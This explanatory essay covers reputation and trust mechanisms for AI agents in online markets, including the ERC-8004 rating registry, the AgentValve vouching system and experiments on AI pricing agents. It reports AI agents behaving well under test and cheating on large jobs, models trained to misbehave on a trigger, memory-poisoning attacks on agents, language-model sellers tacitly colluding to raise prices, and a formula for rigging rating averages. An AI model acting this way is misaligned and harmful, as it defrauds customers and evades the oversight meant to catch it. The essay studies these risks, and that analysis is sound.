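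The premise about persona rests on evidence that a model's character is easy to change. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which an assigned persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic, and another in which therapy-style and philosophical conversations pulled models away from their trained character about seven times as fast. A record is still useful when behavior varies randomly like this, because a buyer can learn that an agent fails on one job in fifty, just as a diner can judge a restaurant with several cooks.

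Systematic variation is worse. An agent might behave well on small jobs, or whenever it seems to be under test, and cheat on a large one. Hu and colleagues conclude that an agent's score is therefore misleading rather than merely imprecise. Their main example is an experiment in which researchers trained models to misbehave on a signal, which shows that such agents are possible but not how common they are. Human sellers can also build up a good name on small sales before a large fraud, but an agent may do this against its operator's wishes. An operator has less reason to take care if much of the misconduct is beyond its control.

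Hu and colleagues argue that an agent can't learn from punishment because its model doesn't change between jobs. In a thought experiment they call a "virtual jail", the agent's context states that it has been punished. The agent apologizes in writing and promises to reform, but it retains none of this once the context resets. They also argue that deterrence needs something like the pain people feel when others exclude them.

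The theory of repeated games requires only that the prospect of future losses affects today's choice, not that the agent feels pain or learns, and the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that this prospect can have that effect. DeepSeek's reasoning model responded to the value of future trade even though its weights never changed, because it worked out what to do from its instructions and the messages. An operator can supply the same information at the start of every job. Detachable memory is still a security problem, and a hijacked agent with a good reputation can do more damage than an unknown one. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a success rate of 98.2%.

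The reply about operators doesn't solve the problem of free copying, because an operator can also escape its record by starting again under a new name. This problem is not specific to language models, and Hu and colleagues overstate the theory behind it. Friedman and Resnick found that a large degree of cooperation can survive when names are free if newcomers accept poor treatment at first, but Hu and colleagues write that they proved cooperation "collapses". Cheng and Friedman's theorem about fake names covers only symmetric scoring rules, but Hu and colleagues say that no scoring rule for agents can withstand them. Hu and colleagues accept that a large enough deposit could make fake names unprofitable, although they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation.

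The disagreement then depends on how often an agent has an operator whom reputation can affect. Hu and colleagues distinguish three cases. The services that companies sell today have identifiable operators, and they accept that holding those operators accountable works. In the second case, agents hire agents that hire others, and the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for conduct they neither understood nor controlled. In the third, the agent has no operator, because another agent created it or its owner abandoned it while it was still running. Hu and colleagues believe trade is moving towards these harder cases. They cite agents on blockchains that already control their own wallets, but don't estimate how much trade such agents do.

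Better training may make an agent's persona more stable, but it won't stop anyone from replacing or copying the agent. Models that keep learning could remember a punishment, but their behaviour would also change more between jobs. Human character changes too, but nobody can copy a person, reset one to an earlier state, or replace one with another unnoticed.

Their strongest answer is that the RepuNet, gossip and CoopEval experiments don't show that reputation works when a cheat can return under a new identity. RepuNet, in which agents cut ties with bad partners, worked because its designers kept identities and configurations fixed. In the gossip experiments and CoopEval, agents could not change names either.

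### Upgrades, copies and names for sale

When an operator upgrades its agent's model, buyers have reason to want to know, because a different model can change how an agent trades, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. Hu and colleagues suggest resetting an agent's reputation whenever its configuration changes. But an honest operator that updates every month would then have to accept a newcomer's disadvantages every month, and might put off a security fix to avoid them. A reset would also help dishonest operators by erasing their bad records. It would be better to keep any history of cheating attached to the operator's name and show buyers the current version's performance separately.

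An operator can run a thousand copies of an agent under one shared name or give each copy its own. Suppose each copy does ten jobs a day and makes one cent of profit per job. If each has its own name, a copy that cheats risks losing ten cents a day in profit. If they share a name, it risks losing $100 a day, so a shared name is a much stronger deterrent. A shared name also prevents the copies from posing as independent traders and reviewing one another.

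The drawback is that one faulty or hijacked copy can damage the reputation of the rest. As with false reports, a permanent ban after one failure would soon put any busy seller out of business, so buyers should judge a large operator by its failure rate.

Operators can also sell their names. This may solve the last-round problem, since an operator that plans to leave next week still has a reason to be honest. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* makes this argument for firms and finds that owners work hard until the end of their careers so they can sell a good reputation. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

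But a buyer of the name may plan to cheat. In his earlier paper, Tadelis shows that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. The risk is greater with agents because they can take many orders quickly. Suppose a name brings in 100 jobs a day at a profit of one cent each. An honest buyer planning to use it for a year would pay at most $365. A cheat that could take ten thousand orders before word got round would collect $800, so it could outbid the honest buyer. Filipovich (2000) disputes the optimistic view even for ordinary firms, finding in several model economies that trade in names does not improve outcomes and can worsen them.

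Telling customers each time a name is sold would let them be careful with the new owner. But *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* warns that the market for names can collapse if sales become public, and the departing owner would then lose its reason to stay honest. For eight-cent jobs, where a new owner can cheat thousands of customers in a minute, disclosure is probably still safer.

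Reputation can still discipline an agent whose operator nobody can trace. Somebody must profit from the agent's name, but buyers don't have to know who. An anonymous operator with $100 a day to lose has the same reason to protect its business as a registered firm with the same amount at stake. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that people also care about the esteem their pseudonyms earn. However, if reputation fails, buyers can't sue an operator they can't trace.

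If nobody profits from the agent, its conduct depends on the software alone. An abandoned agent that keeps its own wallet may still protect its future income if instructed to, as some models did in the gossip experiments. If it doesn't, buyers who know its record can prevent further losses by excluding it, but the threat of exclusion will not have deterred it.

### Identifiers, credentials and proofs

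The simplest remedy is a lasting identifier for each agent. In one proposal that Hu and colleagues discuss, the identifier comes with safety certificates, the deployer's identity, and a history of incidents. Proponents compare the identifier to the registration number on an aircraft's tail. Hu and colleagues object that major changes to an aircraft require a new certificate and leave physical traces, while an operator can rewrite an agent's prompt without anybody noticing.

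Something must also stop the operator from getting a new identifier. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "identity shedding" for keeping an agent's abilities and money while dropping its record, much as a debtor can hide behind a shell company. The paper proposes credentials that the holder can't transfer. As a precedent, it cites maritime law, which has long treated ships as liable in their own right even when the owners are distant or unknown. The comparison is limited because a court can't seize a wallet if nobody will give up the key, whereas a port can detain a ship.

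A credential that can't be transferred would also prevent operators from selling their names, which would remove the incentive that a possible sale gives to operators who are about to leave. In practice such sales might just continue in secret, since an operator could hand over the key to the wallet or sell the company that holds it.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes registering agents in three tiers, much as the law registers companies. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration defines its legal attributes and offers some legal protection to encourage operators to sign up. Full registration requires a bond and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes. A buyer could accept basic registration for an eight-cent job and insist on a bond for a large one.

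All this reduces operators' privacy. A lasting name lets competitors see what an agent buys and infer what its operator is planning. If the name can be traced to a real person, it can reveal far more. Friedman and Resnick mention whistleblowers and members of AIDS support groups, who need to build trust without disclosing who they are.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is an anonymous "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer checks each applicant's real identity and grants only one identifier per person in each market. A cryptographic method called a blind signature keeps the issuer from learning which identifier each person receives. Friedman and Resnick explain it with an analogy to carbon paper. The applicant writes a new identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and signs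 the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter. The applicant then shows other traders the signed letter. The issuer could still guess who owns a new identifier if it appears just after an application, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs.

Traders can refuse to trust anyone without such an identifier. A cheat then loses as much as they would under real names, and newcomers don't have to accept worse treatment until they've earned trust. But this is difficult to apply to firms because, unlike a person, a firm can split into fifty subsidiaries, and the issuer would have to trace each one to its owners. Anyone with an undeserved bad record is also unable to start again. The system's privacy depends on the size of each market. If one identifier covers all trade between agents, a cheat has more to lose, but observers can link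 all of an operator's dealings. Separate identifiers for each market make that linking harder, but they let a cheat start again in the next market.

None of these credentials shows whether the agent's software has changed. An operator can attest to the software's configuration by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, prompt and tools, which changes if any of them does, along with proof that the agent is running them. Hu and colleagues describe work on zero-knowledge proofs, which could confirm that a configuration is unchanged without revealing a secret prompt to competitors.

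Deciding what the fingerprint should cover is difficult. An agent's memory changes with every job, so a fingerprint that includes it would keep changing too, but one that leaves it out would miss a false memory planted by an attacker. Many operators also rent their models from another company, which would have to take part in the proof. Even an unchanged agent may be dishonest, since the same software can respond differently to a new customer or a larger sum.

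### What was in use by late 2026

By late 2026, companies had made the most progress on proving that a person had authorised an agent's purchase. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the industry group FIDO Alliance, lists several systems, including Mastercard's Agent Pay, its Verifiable Intent framework and Google's Agent Payments Protocol. He wrote in September that real deployments existed but that companies still hesitated when much was at stake, because nobody had a reliable way to confirm who or what was behind an agent.

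Such systems mainly protect sellers and banks from unauthorised purchases. A buyer of an eight-cent analysis instead needs to know whether the seller will deliver, and the tools in use for this were weaker. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find and work with one another, has each agent present a card that describes what it can do. Hu and colleagues note that agents' operators write these cards themselves and that the protocol is designed to hide how an agent works. In May 2026, they described proofs of configuration as a subject of current research.

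New names remained easy to get in open markets such as OKX's. The public registry ERC-8004 gives agents lasting names and a shared place for their records. But it ties each identity to a wallet address, so an operator can replace the agent's software and keep the record, or open another wallet and leave the record behind.

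## A public reputation registry in use: ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents, and ratings of them, on public blockchains. People from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. It has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026. Anyone can read a public blockchain or, for a small fee, add to it, and nobody can delete old entries. ERC-8004 therefore provides a record that every trader can see, as the theory of reputation requires, but the theory also requires most of the record to be true.

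### The three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, like the tokens people use to trade digital art. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description, and the web addresses of its services. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's ratings go with it.

Each feedback record in the reputation registry contains the agent's number, the reviewer's wallet address and a numerical value. The reviewer can add two short tags that name what the value measures, such as "uptime", and a link to a file with more detail, which may include proof of payment. A reviewer can revoke a rating, but it stays visible. Anyone can post a reply, for example to show that the seller gave a refund. The registry has no official score. A buyer's agent can request an average after choosing which reviewers and tags to include.

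The validation registry is for work that needs an independent check. An agent would ask a named validator to examine a job, perhaps by running it again, and the validator would post a score from 0 to 100. Singh wrote in September 2026 that the developers had withdrawn this registry to rework it, so only the other two were in official use.

An agent's owner, and any wallet the owner has approved to manage the agent, can't rate it. Every other wallet can, including one that the owner created a minute ago, and the reviewer doesn't have to show that it bought anything. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) displays a rating of 80 from the day after launch, with the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The rating mentions no job or payment.

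Earlier drafts had stricter rules for feedback. The first, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), required a seller to authorise a customer's feedback when it accepted the job. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. In the standard's public discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one contributor urged the developers to drop both the authorisation and the compulsory score, arguing that authorisation inhibited feedback without stopping fake identities. The version that went live dropped the authorisation and the limit of 100 but still requires every rating to include a number.

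The contributor was right that a seller could authorise its own second wallet. A seller could also refuse to authorise customers who seemed likely to complain. But authorisation prevented strangers from leaving bad ratings, and the limit on scores would have blocked the simplest attack on the live version.

### What the registries contained

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026), Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

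| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |

Most entries were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 entries, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Bulk registration can be legitimate, since some platforms register agents for their users. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed almost all of them on to separate addresses. But 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a file when the study ended, so many ratings were for entries that had no information for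 buyers about what was for sale.

The ratings also used incompatible scales. On Base, 730 records tagged "revenues" gave amounts averaging more than $1,600, while 2,946 records tagged "trade" all had the value 0 and 957 tagged "miner-vouch" all had the value 1. Scales can differ even within a single tag. Under "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers apparently marked out of 5 and others out of 100. If one customer gives a seller 5 out of 5 and another gives it 86 out of 100, the registry's average is 45.5, even though both customers rated the seller highly.

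### How one rating moves an average

The registry accepts values up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, and its summary is a plain average. Suppose an agent has nine ratings that average 50, and its operator wants an average of 90. The nine ratings total 450, and ten ratings averaging 90 would total 900, so the operator needs only one more rating of 450, submitted from a new wallet.

In general, if an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

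(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The same method can ruin a competitor. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, which add up to about 155,045. One rating of −155,045 would reduce its average to zero. Honest ratings offer no protection, because the attacker can simply choose a larger number.

A limit of 100 would stop this attack but not a slower one. To raise the agent's average from 50 to 90, the operator would need 36 ratings of 100, which would cost about ten cents in fees on Base. Real agents are usually easier to promote because they have few ratings. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed one more rating of 100 to bring its average above 90.

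The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace had received a median of 70 cents, about 259 times the fee for one rating there, though past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain. In the eight-cent bargain, a fake rating on Base would cost about a thirtieth of the price of a single analysis.

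### Who wrote the ratings

To find operators posing as many reviewers, the researchers traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. Every wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. If one address first funded several reviewers, directly or through other wallets, they treated those reviewers as a group that might be coordinated. They then recalculated the ratings without these groups.

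| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared funder doesn't prove coordination, because unrelated people can have the same first funder if they withdrew money from the same crypto exchange or if the same platform funded their wallets. The researchers excluded funders that were programs, but they don't report excluding exchanges or checking the method on wallets whose owners they knew. The method also misses attackers who fund each wallet from a different source. The percentages are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low, and the one for BNB Smart Chain represents only about 45 wallets.

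Some groups of reviewers behaved in ways that make an innocent explanation unlikely. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a program. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets never did anything again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of that blockchain's total, and 73% of those ratings had the value 70.

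Coordinated ratings are not necessarily paid praise, however. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. The evidence for deliberate promotion is strongest on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that offered a service. Elsewhere, much of the feedback may come from scripts that rate whatever is listed.

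The shortage of evidence behind the ratings is better established than the coordination, because it doesn't depend on tracing funders. Almost no record referred to a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent anyone the kind of payment x402 uses. Some of the others may have paid from a different wallet or in another way, but buyers checking the registry couldn't tell.

### The defence that others will filter

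ERC-8004's designers never presented the raw average as trustworthy. In their pre-launch draft, they acknowledged that fake identities could inflate an agent's reputation, and said the protocol's contribution was to make feedback public in a common format. They expected other services to build reputation systems on top of this feedback, for example by deciding which reviewers to trust. Singh reports that participants in the early discussions feared a single official score would encourage monopoly and gaming. RNWY's *Why AI Agents Need Watchtowers* (2026) reports that Davide Crapis, one of the designers, has since proposed independent "watchtowers" to monitor agents and reviews.

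Some services already filter ratings. According to Quicknode's guide to its explorer (2026), the site averages only values between 0 and 100, which removes extreme ratings but still counts 5 out of 5 as 5 out of 100. A scoring service described in the discussion of *ERC-8210*, a proposal for insuring agents' work, looks for shared funders and new wallets. Its operators were considering ignoring fake reviews instead of lowering the rated agent's score, because anyone can plant fake praise on a competitor to get it penalised.

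Xiong and colleagues reply that the filters lack reliable information. Tags have no fixed meaning, the expected system for judging reviewers doesn't exist yet, and outside scorers start from the same unsupported ratings. This is a strong reply, because removing false ratings doesn't supply true ones. After the researchers applied their own filter, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no ratings left. A buyer can instead count only reviewers it already trusts, but it will find few of them in a small market of strangers.

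Separate filters also leave traders without the shared opinion of each seller that strict rules for judging conduct need.

### Faults of this design and faults of open registries

The developers could fix several of these problems without closing the registry to strangers, because they chose the unlimited values, the undefined tags and the plain average. They also set no limit on how often a reviewer can rate the same agent, and on Base one reviewer rated one agent 1,181 times. Records don't carry over between blockchains. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on one chain were unrelated to scores on the other.

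Any registry open to strangers would have the other problems. Its records don't show whether two wallets belong to one person or whether an analysis was any good. Honest customers gain little from reporting, so fake ratings can easily outnumber theirs. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents* (ACTA), a proposal to hide reviewers' identities, warns that competitors can also read the registry to learn who deals with whom. But hiding reviewers' addresses would make groups of fake reviewers harder to trace.

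### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team, but the reputation registry's main rules had not changed by September 2026. At that time, Singh described ERC-8004 as a draft running on more than twenty networks, where anyone with a wallet could still rate any agent they didn't own or manage. By October, people had registered more than 550,000 agents on blockchains, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

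One fix is to require proof of payment for every rating. The registry already has a field for this, but nobody checks what reviewers write in it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The registry would have to confirm that the reviewer paid the agent it was rating, which is difficult when money passes through an escrow program. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 led to one shared escrow address, so the payment doesn't show which agent the customer hired.

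Even a verified payment doesn't prove that a trade was real, because an operator can buy an eight-cent analysis from itself and lose only the fees. This probably happens already, since Bankless' *x402 v2 and the road to agentic commerce* reports that the data firm Artemis classed only 53% of x402 transactions as legitimate. Proof of payment would be stronger evidence of real trade if part of each payment went to someone the operator doesn't control.

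Another repair is to define a unit and range for each tag, reject values outside it, and replace the average with the median. No single rating could then move a score very far. An attacker would need to write about half of an agent's ratings to control its score, which is hard if the agent has a thousand honest customers but easy if it has two. Capping each reviewer's influence helps only if reviewers can't easily create more wallets, so Xiong and colleagues suggest capping the combined influence of wallets with the same funder. But honest customers who funded their wallets from the same exchange might then count as a single reviewer, and attackers would have reason to find separate funders.

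Xiong and colleagues also propose that reviewers put up a deposit, which they would lose if somebody successfully disputed the rating. A contributor to the standard's discussion thread wanted rated agents to put up deposits too, in proportion to the value of the jobs they accept. Someone running ten thousand fake agents would then need a deposit for each one. As with other deposits, somebody would have to judge the disputes. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested any of their proposed fixes.

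### Vouching instead of scores

Zhang and colleagues propose AgentValve, a system that relies on trust between traders instead of a public score. Before a payment goes through, it checks whether traders whom the buyer trusts, directly or through others, vouch for the seller up to the amount of the payment. The idea comes from Bazaar, an earlier system for limiting fraud in online marketplaces.

Suppose Ann's agent trusts Bob's agent for up to 20 cents, and Bob's trusts a seller for up to 10. Ann's agent wants to buy an eight-cent analysis from the seller, whom it has never met. AgentValve proceeds as follows:

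1. It finds the path from Ann to Bob to the seller and confirms that each link has at least eight cents of trust available.
2. It sends Ann's eight cents directly to the seller and reserves eight cents of trust on both links, so that no other payment can use it.
3. If Ann's agent reports that the analysis was good, the reserved trust becomes available again, and Ann's agent gains a direct link to the seller worth eight cents.
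4. If it reports that the analysis was bad, both links permanently lose eight cents of trust.
5. If it gives a neutral report, or none before a deadline, the reserved trust becomes available again and no new link forms.

Ann doesn't get her money back in any of these cases. The system protects buyers by limiting how many of them a cheat can reach before complaints use up the trust. If honest traders' links to a cheat and all its fake identities add up to 80 cents, those traders can have at most ten eight-cent payments at risk at once. The fakes can vouch for one another without limit, but every path to them from an honest buyer must cross one of the links that make up the 80 cents. They therefore all share this limited trust, unlike fake accounts under the max-flow rule.

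A new seller pays non-refundable dues and receives an equal amount of trust from a "TrustRoot", a trader that the system assumes to be honest. If a cheat pays 80 cents, that initial trust therefore puts at most 80 cents of honest traders' money at risk at any one time. An honest newcomer can reuse the trust after each successful sale. Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, so the system still depends on an authority at the start.

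Dishonest buyers could make false complaints to destroy trust between honest traders. To do this, a buyer needs a link to an honest trader, which it gets only by paying for something and rating it positively. A false complaint uses up that link as well. If paths can have at most six links, an attacker can destroy at most five dollars of trust between honest traders for each dollar it has paid to honest sellers. Each of those dollars may cost the attacker less than a dollar, since it keeps what it bought and may get a refund.

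Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a network built from Ethereum transfers between owners of registered agents from January to August 2026. They added up to 10,000 fake identities to groups they had labelled as attackers. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes under simple rules that set payment limits by counting good ratings or adding up past sales, but it did not grow under AgentValve. This confirms that the program does what the proof predicts, but the researchers did not test it against attackers who could adapt to it.

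The same tests suggest that the present market is too sparse for vouching. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and fewer than 2% of buyer-seller pairs had any path between them. Of 100 pairs with a path, 44 lacked enough trust for the payment whatever the settings. The tests also counted every past transfer as a satisfied purchase, so a real network might have even less trust. Removing the most important link disconnected 12% of connected pairs. In simulated networks where every agent had six links, nearly all payments went through when the limits on the number and length of paths were generous.

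Approving a payment over a single link costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, and feedback costs a few cents more. These fees could exceed the price of an eight-cent analysis. A cheaper blockchain would help. In Xiong and colleagues' data, a rating cost about a twentieth as much on Base as on Ethereum.

AgentValve limits how much honest traders can lose at one time, but not their total losses. A patient cheat can earn more trust through honest sales and then steal up to the higher limit. If buyers don't notice invented numbers until after the deadline, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the seller can cheat as many buyers a second time.

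## Collusion: the same enforcement turned against outsiders

Sellers who promise one another to keep prices high can enforce that promise by the same means as a promise to a customer. A cartel is a group of competitors who keep prices high together. Courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements, so a cartel's members have to make their own rules, watch one another and punish anyone who undercuts the rest. This makes a cartel a form of private ordering. Unlike honest trade, which benefits both sides, a cartel gains at its customers' expense.

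*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested pricing software in a market that later researchers have reused. Two sellers offer similar products. Most customers choose the cheaper one, and some buy nothing if both cost too much. Suppose an item costs a dollar to make and 1,000 customers arrive each round. If each seller sets the price that earns it the most given the other's price, both charge about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about $1.92. If one seller charged that price, the other would earn the most by undercutting it at $1.66.

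| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $223 | $223 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $337 | $337 |
| First charges $1.66, second $1.92 | $410 | $202 |

At $1.92, each buyer pays 45 cents more than under competition, and about 210 customers who would have bought at $1.47 go without.

Undercutting gains a seller $73 in that round. If the other seller then charges $1.47 forever, the undercutter earns $114 less in every later round than it would have under the cartel. By the same calculation as for two honest traders, keeping the price up pays if the discount factor δ is at least 73/(73 + 114), or about 0.39. Honest trade in the earlier prisoner's dilemma needed a δ of at least 1/2, so agents patient enough for honest trade would also be patient enough for this cartel.

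Collusion is explicit if the sellers agree on prices, for example by message. It is tacit if they make no agreement but each keeps its price up because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts. The law treats the two differently. Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, cites a Supreme Court ruling that describes tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

Prices can also be high because sellers misjudge the market. A seller that always charges twice its cost may overcharge regardless of what its competitors do. Customers lose as much as they would to a cartel, but better software may be enough to correct the mistake, because the seller could earn more by cutting its price. A cartel member already knows what it would gain from a cut but holds back because it expects retaliation.

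### Software that learns to charge more

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running estimate of what each price earns in each situation, including later profits. Their programs couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program undercut its rival, the rival punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually recovered.

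Critics doubted that firms would use such programs, which need long and costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit. Because language models come already trained, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two of them the same task for 300 rounds. The researchers instructed each agent in everyday language to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. The agents saw each other's past prices but did not know that the competitor was software. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and the result also held for the newer model GPT-5.2.

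Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but profits under the first version came close to a monopolist's. A regulator would have little reason to object to the wording of either version.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset the market to an earlier round and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another run that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. Worry about a price war therefore helped keep prices high, but the experiment doesn't show that the competitor would have started one. The agents also tended to charge less after a competitor charged less. That fits punishment, but a seller that only wants to keep its customers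 would do the same.

### Forcing a seller to cheat

A cartel depends on what would happen if a member cheated, and if nobody cheats, nobody sees the punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore made one seller cheat in a copy of the market. Their audit works as follows:

1. Pause a running market and copy it, including the agents' notes and histories and the random numbers that will shape their later choices.
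2. In the copy, force one seller to cut its price for a single round.
3. Let both markets continue, and compare what the other seller does in each.

Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the audit forces one down to $1.63. If the other seller charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy but $1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut. A partial response proves little, because a seller interested only in current profit would also lower its price to keep customers. In this market, such a seller would match 29% to 44% of the cut, or about 5 to 8 cents. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and makes the cut unprofitable.

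They added three checks. They ran agents that had no reason to collude, such as ones told that only the current round counts. They also ran agents instructed to punish, to confirm that the audit would catch them. Finally, they multiplied all costs and prices by ten, as if the market had switched currencies. A seller that responds to the market should also multiply its prices by ten, while one that follows a fixed habit may not.

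Besides the pricing market, they used a trading market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth. Large orders move the price against these traders, so they earn the most as a group if they form a cartel in which each orders less than it would under competition.

### Enforcers, deterred sellers and habits

The clearest results come from Tran and Yu, who trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more in earlier attempts. They trained it against three kinds of competitor and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

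| Competitor in training | Price against its own copy | Profit compared with competition | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut on the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | Near the competitive price | About the same | None | No clear effect |
| Seller that copies the model's last price | Twice cost | 1.50 times | None | Gains |
| Seller that keeps undercutting | Twice cost | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | Loses |

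The last two pairs charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, so nobody could tell them apart by their accounts. In the market with 1,000 customers, each seller earns $333 a round at a price of $2.00. A seller that cuts its price to $1.80 for one round earns $421 in that round. In the second pair, nothing happens afterwards, so the cheat keeps the extra $88. In the third pair, the cut leads to several rounds of lower prices, and the cheat ends up about $40 worse off.

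The second pair consists of deterred sellers. During training, the competitor immediately answered any price cut with its own, so the model learned not to cut. The competitor never cut first, so the model had no practice in responding to a cut. Two deterred sellers therefore keep prices high because each has learned to avoid a punishment that neither would carry out. The model in the third pair had learned to match cuts because matching was profitable against a competitor that kept undercutting, and nobody had trained it to support a cartel.

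Habit alone can also produce a cartel's profits. In the trading market, models trained against their own copies learned to set their order size to exactly the number their prompt gave as the asset's value. In one version of the market, this earned them about 15% more than competition would have, as much as a cartel could expect. But they completely ignored a competitor's larger orders and traded the same way when they were alone in the market.

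The enforcement in the third pair was fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and narrowly in two of those four. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until the high prices collapsed. Price cuts of up to 5% were also profitable even when the other seller matched them, because $2.00 is above the monopoly price and a small cut by both sellers brings them closer to it.

None of the language models learned on its own to start a costly price war, although a war would have deterred the undercutting competitor. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, and in each run the model tried a war 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses. When the researchers forced wars into one response in ten, the model learned to use them, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

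Q-learning programs try every price, and in 49 of 50 runs they did discover the price war, with about 30 times as much experience. In the ordinary pricing game, they responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, which confirms what Calvano and colleagues had found. In the trading market, programs of the same kind ordered less than they would under competition but never punished anyone. Random price movements had made large orders look unprofitable early on, and the programs stopped trying them.

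Language models that received only a prompt rarely punished. None of the trading models did so unless told to, and of the nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 did. It matched a 10% price cut in full, while a seller interested only in current profit would have matched 37% of it. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the other models' prices came from habits. Multiplying the currency by ten changed their prices relative to the market in six of seven tests. Some open models wrote about price wars in up to 16% of their responses but never fought one.

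These results weaken part of the evidence from Fish and colleagues. In their set-up, Tran and Yu found the same statistical link between a seller's price and its competitor's previous price in a model that had been told to ignore the future and so had no reason to punish.

The audit leaves open whether today's leading models can run a cartel. The trained models had only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and GPT-5.2, the strongest pricing agent in the test, was the one that punished price cuts. A seller that retaliates only against repeated cuts could also pass, because the audit forces one cut at a time. Regulators would also have to build a replica of the market, since they can't copy a live one.

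### How many sellers there are

Economists have long expected larger cartels to be harder to hold together. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with two to five sellers running on an open model based on DeepSeek-R1. They ran each market ten times for up to 1,000 rounds and treated prices as settled once they stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row. They defined sustained collusion as prices settling above the competitive level.

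| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price for that many sellers | Markup over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

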